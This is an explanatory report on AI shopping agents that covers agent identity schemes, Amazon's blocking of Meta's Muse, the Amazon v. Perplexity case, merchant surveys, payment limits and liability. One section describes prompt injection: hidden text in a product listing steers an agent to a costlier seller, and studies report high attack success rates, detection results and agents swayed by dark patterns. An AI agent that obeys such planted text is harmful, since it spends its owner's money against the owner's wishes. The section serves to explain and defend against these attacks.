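This privacy makes the system harder to run. A shop can't give more initial access to visitors with a strong endorsement, because that would reveal who issued it, so every visitor must start with a limit low enough for the weakest issuer the shop accepts. PACT also wouldn't give the data service a customer record, since it deliberately prevents the service from recognizing a returning visitor.

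rud.is (2026) objects that many legitimate visitors have no company to vouch for them, including security researchers, archives that copy websites, and users of less common browsers. Mozilla's answer for visitors without endorsements is to fall back on CAPTCHAs or logins, as sites do now. But Mozilla also says that bots already solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, so that fallback won't keep many bots out.

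Another objection is that people could collect tokens in bulk for abuse. rud.is warns that the remedy would be to make devices prove they run approved software. Google proposed such a system, Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla opposes making web access depend on such checks because device makers could then decide which browsers people may use.

Galilee and colleagues list PACT among the "open standards that anyone can implement", which seems premature. In June, Mozilla described the design as a sketch that still needed thorough privacy and security analysis, and hadn't yet submitted draft specifications to the standards bodies.

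### Should agents have to give a name?

Agents won't have to give their cloudflare.pay names. Papper expects sites to treat unidentified agents like VPN users, who are "not inherently untrustworthy" but have to prove themselves more. An agent that doesn't give its name might face Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, and each business could decide whether to favor agents that do.

Mozilla says sites routinely block VPN users or send them through endless CAPTCHAs, which makes the comparison less reassuring. An unnamed agent in Kitesurf could fare even worse, because the browser can't handle some bot challenges. If enough sites turned such agents away, agents would need a name in practice, even though it is officially optional.

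Meunier and Major write that sites can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives sites no reason to treat unsigned requests differently. They leave the decision to each site.

Anonymity protects privacy because sellers could use an agent's permanent name to track its owner. If an agent gave the same name to a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the two could combine what they knew about its owner. Meunier and Major warn against tying a signing key to an individual for this reason, and prefer keys that represent a company or a role. A name such as `research.example.cloudflare.pay` fits that advice when `example` is a company, but not when it is somebody's personal account.

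Roberts mentions an option to stay pseudonymous. An invented name would hide the owner from sellers, but they could still link visits made under it, and Cloudflare would know which account it belonged to. Even without a name, an agent that always paid from the same stablecoin wallet could be easy to recognize by its wallet address.

Sellers have good reasons to want names as well. A data service that gets a refund request has to match it to an earlier purchase, and one that offers discounts to regular customers has to know who they are. Names can also help well-behaved agents, because a site that blocks most bots can make an exception for one it recognizes.

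The value of anonymity depends on the purchase. A shop needs a name and address to deliver a keyboard, so an anonymous agent protects the buyer mainly while the agent compares products. A data service can deliver its figures without knowing who asked for them, and at a cent per request it has little to lose from a bad customer.

### Disputes over who gets which name

Soon after Cloudflare opened reservations, some people complained that others had taken their names. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News user, merek, who found a company name and several variants already reserved. Merek already had trouble with an impersonator's website and asked what purpose such a reservation could have besides fraud, since Cloudflare didn't check who owned the matching domain. Another user, nikolay, said losing a preferred name was a reason not to use the product, and contrasted the launch with Meta's, which had given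 people advance notice.

Cloudflare doesn't appear to have answered these complaints directly. According to its documentation of 19 August, it gives out names first come, first served and can reject or reclaim one for any reason. Trademark owners can use its general abuse form. Customers who want to change a name, even after a rebrand, have to ask Cloudflare's support staff.

These rules make the names weaker evidence of whose agent is visiting. If a stranger has reserved a company's name, a seller may mistake the stranger's agent for the company's. Cloudflare could reduce this risk by asking anyone who wants the name `example` to prove that they control a matching domain. Web Bot Auth already provides similar evidence when an operator publishes its key on its own domain.

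The web address can mislead people too. In *Web Security is Too Hard*, ericlaw (2026), who works on Microsoft's security software, describes mistaking the genuine sign-up page for a phishing attack. He was hurrying to claim a name when the page asked for permission to use his Cloudflare account. Cloudflare's own AI assistant wrongly told him it was an attack. He notes that anyone can buy a `.pay` domain for $20, so an impostor could register something like `cloudflarepayments.pay`. He would have preferred an address within `cloudflare.com`.

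In a Hacker News discussion of how much control Cloudflare would gain, eddythompson80 argued that agents need an identity that works across unrelated sites, and that the difficulty has been agreeing on who should provide it. In this user's view, Cloudflare wants to become that provider, which would give it a lot of power over the internet.

Galilee and colleagues say that site owners can choose identity providers other than Cloudflare. This is true of Web Bot Auth, since operators can publish their keys on any domain. But Cloudflare controls every name in cloudflare.pay, and if it reclaimed an agent's name, the agent could lose the reputation it had built with sellers.

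## How are merchants and websites responding to shopping agents?

Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and is suing Perplexity over a different one, while Shopify has built tools for agents into many of the shops that use its software. Most merchants can't respond so decisively. In a March 2026 survey, fewer than a quarter said they could clearly identify visits and purchases that came through AI.

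A site can block agents, treat them like any other visitor, admit only those that identify themselves, charge them, or give them a separate way to buy. It can also combine these policies. For example, Galilee and colleagues imagine a publisher that admits agents that pay for its content and blocks those that don't. The best choice depends mainly on how the site makes money.

### How much automated traffic is shopping?

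Automated systems make 57.4 percent of web requests worldwide and 68.6 percent in North America, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents a Browser of Their Own* (2026).

These figures count requests, not visitors, and cover every kind of bot, including crawlers, the programs that copy pages for search engines and AI companies. They therefore don't measure shopping. A crawler that copies a million product pages adds a million requests without buying anything, while an agent might need fewer than a hundred to buy a keyboard. Galilee and colleagues say that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots comes from refetching pages that haven't changed.

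The figures could also miss some shopping agents. An agent may run in a browser on the shopper's computer and send Chrome's user-agent string, which makes its requests look much like a person's.

### What the surveys measure

PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, also reports that nearly 132 million American adults have shopped with AI assistance. That is about half of all adults, but most of these shoppers probably haven't let an agent buy anything.

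The count depends heavily on the definition. *The 50 Million Consumer Migration* (2026), a survey by the company's research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, implies that about 60 million American adults had used AI to research retail products, less than half of the 132 million. The survey covered 1,969 adults in June, in a sample balanced by age, gender, education and income. About 53 percent of adults, or roughly 139 million, used AI for personal tasks of any kind. The 132 million would have to include nearly all of them, so it presumably counts people who have only asked a chatbot about a product.

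In PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 23 percent of 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates said they could clearly identify both AI-driven traffic and the resulting purchases. Visa Acceptance Solutions, a Visa company, commissioned the report. PYMNTS's November article puts this figure directly after the one for American adults, but the merchant figure covers all three countries.

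Probably fewer than 23 percent of merchants can reliably spot agents. Merchants were judging their own abilities, and "AI-driven traffic" may include people who click on a shop's link in ChatGPT, who are easier to recognize than an agent that poses as an ordinary browser.

### Blocking agents

Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on the evening of 20 September 2026, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). People who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, but Meta had declined.

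Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. She said companies that offer to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Muse only partly, because a delivery app is a middleman with its own relationship to the restaurant, while Muse's users already have Amazon accounts and are asking software to use them.

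Amazon's narrower complaints are that Meta never disclosed that Muse would visit the shop, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had written in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because Meta keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. Both companies could be right about the login details, since Meta can store a password without the AI model ever reading it.

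Amazon's commercial reason for the block is to control what shoppers see. It told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalization in its shopping pages, so people see products that don't reflect their shopping history. The advertisements and suggestions around a product also serve no purpose when an agent picks it from the search results.

The block seems to have stopped Muse, at least for the users who saw the popup, but Meta hasn't withdrawn. Amazon may also block agents from Google and OpenAI. The headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says that it plans to.

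Few shops could easily follow Amazon in blocking agents, because a shop has to recognize an agent first. A mistake also does more harm than it did when most bots were crawlers, because the shop may turn away someone who was about to buy.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had already tried to stop another agent through the courts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The dispute has gone through these steps:

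- October 2025: Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome and identify its agents, according to Search Engine Journal.
- November 2025: Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.
- 9 March 2026: Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and told the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports.
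- 17 March: SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported that an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had suspended the order.
- 4 August: Three Ninth Circuit judges threw the order out.
- 10 September: The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- 21 September: Constantin reported that Amazon had filed an amended complaint based on contract law.

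There appears to have been no ruling since September, so the August decision still stands.

#### What each side argues

Perplexity says that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their accounts, and that software working for a user has that user's permissions. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout. It also says Amazon's real aim is to protect its advertising and its efforts to sell shoppers more expensive products.

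Amazon disputes that motive. It told the court that the Assistant would give customers a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw, and might not choose the best price or product. It also raised security concerns. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" in August, when it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Amazon rejects the comparison with Safari because the Assistant does more than display pages and Perplexity itself has likened it to an efficient human shopper.

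Much of the case depends on whether customers' permission is enough to let the Assistant into their accounts. Judge Chesney accepted that customers had given permission, but found that Perplexity also needed it from Amazon, which had refused in writing.

#### Why Amazon lost the injunction

The appeals judges decided the matter on an earlier question, whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. Under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. If Perplexity never accessed the computer, the claim fails.

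*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Comet then carries them out on Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore exchange information with the shopper's computer, not with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or company, not software.

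The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and the judges also worried that under Amazon's reading of it, ordinary users could face criminal charges for using agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). When they weighed the harm to each side, they found Amazon's evidence weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

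#### What the ruling leaves open

The decision covers only the two anti-hacking laws and the facts before the judges, so it doesn't give agents a general right to shop. Because it concerned a preliminary order, Amazon could still win at trial. The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon can keep regulating access through its terms of service.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a company might be liable if it had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. In the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, for example, the defendant's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's computer. Judge Chesney had relied on that case in March.

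Kitesurf is closer to the riskier arrangement because it runs on Cloudflare's network and contacts shops from there. A developer whose agent used it to enter customers' Amazon accounts could therefore rely less on the August ruling than Perplexity can. The judges didn't decide who "accesses" a site in such a case. It could be the shopper, the agent's developer or even Cloudflare.

In its amended complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The judges relied on an account of what those servers do, so it could matter a great deal if Amazon proves that account wrong.

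Contract claims raise a different problem because the most obvious defendants are Amazon's own customers. According to the popup in the Muse dispute, they have agreed to its Conditions of Use. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue them, but Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's post whether they could still face such claims. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. That case suggests that a site can have a claim against a toolmaker even when customers operate the tool.

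Goldman sees no easy answer on policy. If websites could enforce any restriction they liked, people would risk breaking the rules during ordinary browsing. But site owners who clearly refuse agents can reasonably want the law's support, and they need some power to enforce restrictions so they can fend off attacks.

### Treating agents like other visitors

Shops that can't recognize agents admit them by default. In Cloudflare's April demonstration, for example, the Sentry Shop let an automated browser fill a cart, though it may not have detected that the visitor was a bot.

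Galilee and colleagues make a commercial case for deliberately admitting agents. They argue that each agent works for a person or business that is paying for the result, so a site that blocks the agent blocks its own customer. The argument is strongest for shops that earn their money from sales and weaker for those that also sell advertising, because an agent may buy the product without looking at any ads.

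Smaller shops may have the most to gain. In the June survey, 18 percent of people who had used AI to research retail products said they tried a retailer or site they had never used. PYMNTS Intelligence estimates that this is 10.8 million shoppers. Another 27 percent chose a different brand. An established seller such as Amazon has less need to be discovered and can lose sales when shoppers change their habits.

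Admitting agents also makes it easier to compare a shop's prices with those of its competitors, which can hurt the seller. In the same survey, 43 percent said AI had helped them find a better price. The merchants in the March survey saw more opportunities than threats in agents overall, but they objected to giving AI control over prices, to taking responsibility for fraud, and to agents that move customers to competitors.

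### Admitting only identified agents

A shop that knows which agent is visiting can admit one company's agent, refuse another's, and trace a disputed order to the agent that placed it. In its October letter, Amazon asked Perplexity to have its agent identify itself. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he expects the company to work with outside agents over time, on its own terms.

Kitesurf's user-agent string identifies it as Chrome, as Comet's does, so an agent that relied on the string would face the same objection. An agent could instead sign its requests with Web Bot Auth or, if it pays by card, use Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol.

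A site may still refuse an agent that identifies itself. In her statement, Hendrickson demanded that agents operate openly and accept a refusal. Amazon also asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse, rather than only to make Muse identify itself. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so these demands give its developer a reason not to identify it. A shop could change that by publishing in advance which agents it admits and what they may do.

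Shopify helped announce PACT, the proposal for vouching for visitors without naming them. Under PACT, a shop couldn't favor a particular company's agent.

### Charging agents

Charging for visits makes more sense for a site that sells information than for one that sells goods, because a shop already earns money when the agent buys. If shops charged a cent per product page, an agent that compared 100 pages would spend $1 before it bought an $89 keyboard, and it could save money by ignoring the shops that charged.

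Stocktwits, a social network for investors, is among the first sellers on Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway. It sells information, so an agent that reads it has already used the product. The gateway is still in closed beta, and it is too early to tell whether such sales will be significant.

Galilee and colleagues suggest that a recipe site that never made a profit from advertising could make one by charging a fraction of a cent per fetch, but they don't name such a site or give its costs. At a fifth of a cent per fetch, the site would need 500,000 paid fetches to earn $1,000.

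A site also can't estimate its income from charging bots by multiplying its current bot traffic by a price. If many of today's requests are for pages that haven't changed, bot operators would have a strong reason to stop making them once each request cost money. If they did, the site would save the cost of answering those requests, which may be worthwhile even without any payments.

A site can also charge only for heavy use. Galilee and colleagues give the example of a nonprofit data provider that lets visitors use its service for free up to a limit, then pay to continue. The payments would cover the cost of the extra load, and the service would stay open to people with small requests.

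### A separate route to buy

Shopify helps agents use its merchants' stores. Stores built with its Liquid templates have tools for searching and filling a cart, which agents can call through WebMCP, the draft standard for named actions. Agents can still use the ordinary pages, but the tools are more reliable.

Shopify and Amazon respond differently because their businesses differ. Shopify supplies the software behind other companies' shops, so an order that begins with somebody else's agent is still an order for a Shopify merchant. Amazon runs a marketplace where people search for products, and an outside agent can take over that search. The contrast isn't complete, since Jassy is open to partnerships and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells tools that let agents pay.

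Such a route doesn't have to let an agent complete the purchase alone, and most people don't seem to want that. In early 2026, PYMNTS Intelligence asked 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates what they would let an agent do:

| What the agent would do | Consumers who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Search for products and compare them | 56% |
| Start a purchase for the consumer to approve | 44% |
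| Use saved payment details | 35% |
| Choose how to pay for a $300 purchase, with full discretion | 6% |

Americans were the most reluctant, with 31 percent of those surveyed saying they would never let an agent order on its own, compared with 12 percent in Brazil and 9 percent in the United Arab Emirates. A shop that lets agents fill a cart and then asks the buyer to approve the order would suit many of these people. These are stated preferences, and people may become more or less cautious after using an agent.

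Merchants are more enthusiastic. In PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce*, 86 percent of large companies, 76 percent of mid-sized ones and 78 percent of small ones agreed that delaying adoption risked losing customers. One small fashion business said it was already getting sales from ChatGPT with minimal effort. PayPal has an interest in the result because it wants merchants to use its payment services for such sales.

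Few merchants have prepared for the sales they expect from agents. In the March survey, 67 percent of merchants expected agents to bring in at least 5 percent of their digital sales within two years, but only 15 percent had structured product data ready for agents, and 20 percent were actively planning for them. Without clear data on prices, stock and delivery, an agent may pass over a shop that is willing to sell to it.

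For now, AI mostly affects the earlier stages of a purchase. PYMNTS Intelligence notes that assistants usually send shoppers elsewhere to pay, although 61.7 percent of generative AI users said they were open to paying inside an assistant. Shopify's tools make it easier for an agent to reach the checkout, but that doesn't show how many agents have completed a purchase there.

### Publishers have a different problem

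When an agent buys a keyboard, the shop can still earn its usual profit, but a review site may earn nothing, even if its review led the agent to choose that keyboard. Review sites depend on advertising and on affiliate links, which pay them a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys. An AI assistant that summarizes the review gives the reader little reason to visit the page or click the link. News publishers also worry that readers who get the substance of an article elsewhere may see no reason to subscribe.

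PYMNTS Intelligence estimates that 1.2 million American adults, or 18.5 percent of those who used to begin their retail research at review sites, now begin with AI. That estimate corresponds to only about nine of the survey's 1,969 respondents, so the true number could easily be half or double. A broader and firmer finding is that nearly 37 percent of generative AI users say they visit specialized information sites less often than before.

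Search engines face a similar loss but can offset it better. In the same survey, an estimated 9.5 million adults had switched their starting point from Google search to other companies' AI tools, while another 10.6 million had switched to Google's own AI features. A review site usually has no AI assistant of its own for readers to switch to.

Publishers can block agents, license their content or charge for each use. Blocking protects the content but doesn't bring readers back, and an assistant may use another site's review instead. Licensing tends to suit large publishers that can negotiate with AI companies. Galilee and colleagues argue that payment at the time of reading would let a local newspaper license its articles without negotiating a deal.

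To make up for lost readers, a site would have to charge agents more than the fractions of a cent per request that Cloudflare often mentions. Suppose a review site earns a 4 percent commission on an $89 keyboard, or $3.56, and one reader in a hundred buys it. The site makes an average of about 3.6 cents per reader, so at a tenth of a cent per request, it would need 36 paid requests to replace each lost reader. It could charge 4 cents instead, but an agent that only needed the name of a good keyboard might then look for a free review.

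Galilee and colleagues don't name a shop or publisher that has adopted Cloudflare's new tools for agents. The publisher, the newspaper and the recipe site in their account are hypothetical. Shopify appears only as a partner in PACT.

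## What can go wrong when an agent browses and spends?

Websites can also harm the people who send agents to them. A dishonest seller can steer an agent toward a worse purchase, and some agents choose badly even when nobody interferes. Spending limits cap the loss, but an agent can still waste money within them.

How reliably an agent makes purchases depends largely on the AI model behind it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) had 12 current models buy data from simulated sellers with real stablecoins. The three best models each completed 79 of 80 purchasing tasks correctly, while the worst completed 36.

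### How prompt injection works

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find the cheapest seller of a keyboard on a marketplace. One seller charges $89, while another charges $119 and has added a sentence to its product description, in white text on a white background, telling AI agents to choose its offer. A person can't see the sentence, but the agent reads it and may buy the $119 keyboard.

This is prompt injection, and it works because a model receives the shopper's request and the page's text together. According to *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent has no reliable way to treat the request as an instruction and the page as only information. The agent can't ignore the page, because it needs the descriptions to compare the keyboards. The planted text can work even when it is a plain, visible instruction in a product review.

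Kitesurf runs each page in its own isolate, so a script on one site can't read the shopper's cart on another. But text planted on a page still reaches the model through the browser's normal output, and the model can carry it to other pages. An agent might read an instruction on a review site and follow it later at a shop, even though no code from the review site reached the shop. TechRepublic mentions prompt injection just before it describes Kitesurf's isolation and says a malicious page can't corrupt others, but this holds only for the pages' code, because a malicious page can still influence what the agent does elsewhere.

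Cryptographic signatures don't solve the problem either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signatures to protect orders. The attacker hides instructions in a product's description to make the agent rank that product first. The buyer's own system then prepares a valid order for the wrong product, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything.

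### How often planted text succeeds

Wang and colleagues tested two browser agents in a simulated online shop, running each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 1,872 runs, they planted text in the shop's pages to cause harm such as unwanted purchases, leaked personal information or canceled orders. The attacks succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model.

Cases like the keyboard were among the most dangerous. When the text promoted a product from the category the shopper wanted, the attack succeeded in 71 percent of runs with one agent and 79 percent with the other. For products from a different category, the rates were about 30 percent. Same-category attacks rarely disrupted the shopper's task, so the shopper would usually get a keyboard and might never learn that a cheaper one was available.

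One agent fell for the attack in 97 percent of runs when it started at the planted text, compared with 71 percent when it started from the shop's homepage. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to runs in which the agent got lost before it reached the text. An agent that navigates better could therefore fall for the attack more often, unless it also gets better at resisting it.

Their models date from 2025. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones, mostly with planted text that Perplexity's browser agent had come across on real websites. Seven models were given 1,024 tasks of many kinds, not only shopping. In its original form, the text worked on 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks. When an automated attacker revised it after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5,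 and 79 to 95 percent against the other five.

Attacks that had to make the agent change something, as a purchase does, were harder to carry out than attacks on its answers. The harder attacks succeeded in 8 percent of cases against Sonnet 5 and 29 percent against GPT-5.5, but in at least 59 percent against each of the other models.

The low rates are probably closer to the risk an agent faces on an average page today, and the high rates to what a determined attacker could achieve. Allowing 64 attempts at the same task favors the attacker, but a seller could test attacks on its own copy of a popular agent and publish only the version that worked.

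#### Recognizing an attack is not enough

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 models to identify pages with planted text and, in a separate test, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed the planted text, the same model had recognized it as an attack in the identification test. This is a reason to check each page in a separate step before the agent acts on it.

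The team trained a small detector for this job. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages and wrongly flagged 1 to 7 percent of harmless pages, depending on the page's format, compared with 14 to 15 percent for GPT-6 Astra. At 5 percent, an agent comparing 100 honest product pages would lose about five. The detector may do worse on pages from other sources, since its training and test pages came from the same collection.

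Checking a page in several formats helps catch more attacks. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 74 percent in its best single format and 88 percent with its results for HTML, Markdown and the accessibility tree combined. Browser Run can supply all three from Kitesurf, but the extra text costs more to process.

### Bad choices without hidden instructions

Ordinary sales talk can mislead an agent too. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), researchers added claims about premium quality to a shop's search results and product pages. The agent bought sportswear for $49.99 although it had seen an option for $13.71. Without the added text, agents chose products at or near the lowest price.

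Some agents miss the best offer even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed models eight products in a mock shop. When the products were identical except that one cost 1 percent less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one in more than 63 percent of trials and GPT-4o in about 25 percent. GPT-4.1, a later model, still missed it about 9 percent of the time when the price difference was small.

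The researchers also shuffled the products and varied their prices and ratings in 500 random arrangements for each of eight product categories. Their estimates imply that, given eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37 percent of the time and the bottom-right one about 4 percent. An unbiased shopper would choose each 12.5 percent of the time. Telling the model to ignore position made little difference.

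Dark patterns, which are website designs meant to manipulate people, can work even better on agents. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested dark patterns in 700 tasks and found that they steered agents to the bad outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with an average of 31 percent for people. Larger models were more susceptible.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft simulation in which agents bought from restaurants and contractors, found instead that Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every kind of manipulation in sellers' descriptions, while several smaller models often paid the sellers who used it. Because the findings differ, a model's size and general ability are a poor guide to whether an agent will be safe in a particular shop.

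Even the strong models in that simulation accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, so a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

That counts against Papper's argument that agents with wallets could compare hundreds of services. Newer models may compare offers better, and so might GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning. But an owner should test whether an agent can choose well among 100 services before paying for it to try them.

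### What the wallet's limits don't check

InfoQ argues that a Virtual Wallet's allowance, seller list and transaction limit set a budget but not rules for how one payment should relate to another. For example, they can't forbid an agent from paying two sellers for the same thing within an hour.

The allowance takes earlier payments into account because it caps their total, but nothing checks whether a series of permitted payments serves the owner's purpose.

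Suppose an owner wants the third-quarter sales figures of 100 companies. The agent has a $10 allowance, a transaction limit of $0.05, and two permitted data services that charge $0.02 per figure. It makes these purchases:

| What the agent buys | Payments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter figures from the first service, by mistake | 100 | $2 |
| The same figures from the other service, as a check | 100 | $2 |
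| The first service's figures again, after it asks for a second payment | 100 | $2 |
| Figures for 200 companies the owner didn't ask about | 200 | $4 |

All 500 payments go to permitted sellers, stay below the transaction limit and fit within the allowance. The owner has spent $10 and has no third-quarter figures. A rule against buying the same item twice from a seller would have saved $2. To prevent the first mistake, a person or a program would have had to compare the data with the request.

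The allowance still limits the damage to $10. If it renews every week and nobody looks at the results, the agent could waste $520 in a year.

#### Paying twice, within budget

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases when a seller asked for more money for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

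In one task with a budget of $0.024, both models had spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a filing. Opus refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001. Both stayed within the budget, and Sonnet spent less overall, so anyone comparing only the totals would have rated Sonnet the better buyer, even though it was careless to pay again.

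Of the 960 purchasing runs, 175 failed. Chen, Hsieh and Fu tried each model only once per task, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between nine refusals and nine payments is hard to explain by chance. They also work for BlockRun, which operates the service that ran the models.

#### Costs and faults outside the limits

Model fees can be much larger than the payments a wallet controls. On the benchmark's research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, while running the model cost $2.20. At that rate, a $10 data allowance would last about 1,470 questions, and the model would cost more than $3,200 to answer them. An owner who wants to cap the total cost also needs a limit on model fees, perhaps by paying them from the same wallet.

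The spending limits also depend on software that enforces them correctly. If a wallet checked several simultaneous payments before deducting any of them, the payments could together exceed the allowance. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) cites one team that identified five attacks on the payment protocol, x402, and another that confirmed security violations in official developer kits and working services.

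### Getting the money back

A US consumer who pays by credit card can dispute a purchase that doesn't arrive or isn't what the seller agreed to deliver. The card issuer has to credit the account after a reasonable investigation, and the merchant usually bears the loss, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

A stablecoin payment has no such procedure. Once the transfer has settled, the buyer can get the money back only if the recipient sends it. Papper's wallet announcement doesn't mention refunds. The difference looks like this for an American consumer:

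| What went wrong | Credit card | Stablecoin payment through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller delivered nothing | The buyer can dispute the charge | The buyer has to ask the seller |
| The seller delivered the wrong thing | The buyer can dispute the charge | The buyer has to ask the seller |
| The agent chose a poor product that matches its description | The buyer mostly depends on the shop's return policy | The buyer depends on the seller's refund policy |
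| A thief used the payment details | The buyer usually loses at most $50 | The wallet's limits may cap the loss, but recovery is unlikely |

Few buyers would dispute a one-cent data request anyway, but the missing procedure matters when hundreds of small payments go wrong together.

### Who is liable?

#### In the United States

American law limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorized payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual limits at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers, if the consumer notifies the bank properly.

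Those limits may not help when an agent makes a mistake, because the consumer gave it permission to pay. Goodwin explains that under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a payment is presumed authorized if the consumer gave the agent the payment details, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, also accepts apparent authority, which arguably covers such an agent. CBA, a trade association for banks, likewise warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

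The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) recommends that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau update Regulation E. It gives the example of an agent that orders the wrong quantity or buys something at a price a person would recognize as a typo.

Companies have less protection. State law generally holds a company to a bank transfer that nobody there authorized if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. These rules concern banks, so they offer little guidance on a stablecoin wallet, especially since Cloudflare hasn't said who will hold the money.

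Goodwin considers the legal position between customers and banks largely clear. It is less clear whether a user can recover money from the company that supplied the agent. Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. A court would have to consider what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist.

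The same problem arises if the agent buys a more expensive keyboard because it misunderstood the shopper. The shopper may call the charge unauthorized while the bank and the shop consider it valid, as Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* points out. A company that builds its own agent with Kitesurf may have no supplier to blame for the agent's instructions. It could still have a claim against a seller that planted deceptive text, if it can find the seller.

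Card networks are writing some of the missing rules. If a company supplies agents that make payments, Visa requires it to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. Users can still sue a supplier that follows these rules.

#### In the European Union

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the EU already bans misleading sales practices by any trader that targets EU consumers, including traders based elsewhere. So a seller that plants deceptive text may be breaking existing law. But the ban doesn't settle whether the shopper, the agent's supplier or a payment company bears the loss.

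Banks in the EU must generally refund payments that a customer didn't authorize. As in the United States, it's unclear how far an agent can stray from its instructions before a payment counts as unauthorized. EU shoppers can also return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, but they usually can't return data once it has arrived.

Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for handling payment disputes, says no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by agents. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November, would be the first. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the subjects the act covers.

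The proposal would also ban traders from running websites likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and let the Commission fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, so they won't help anyone whose agent makes a mistake now.

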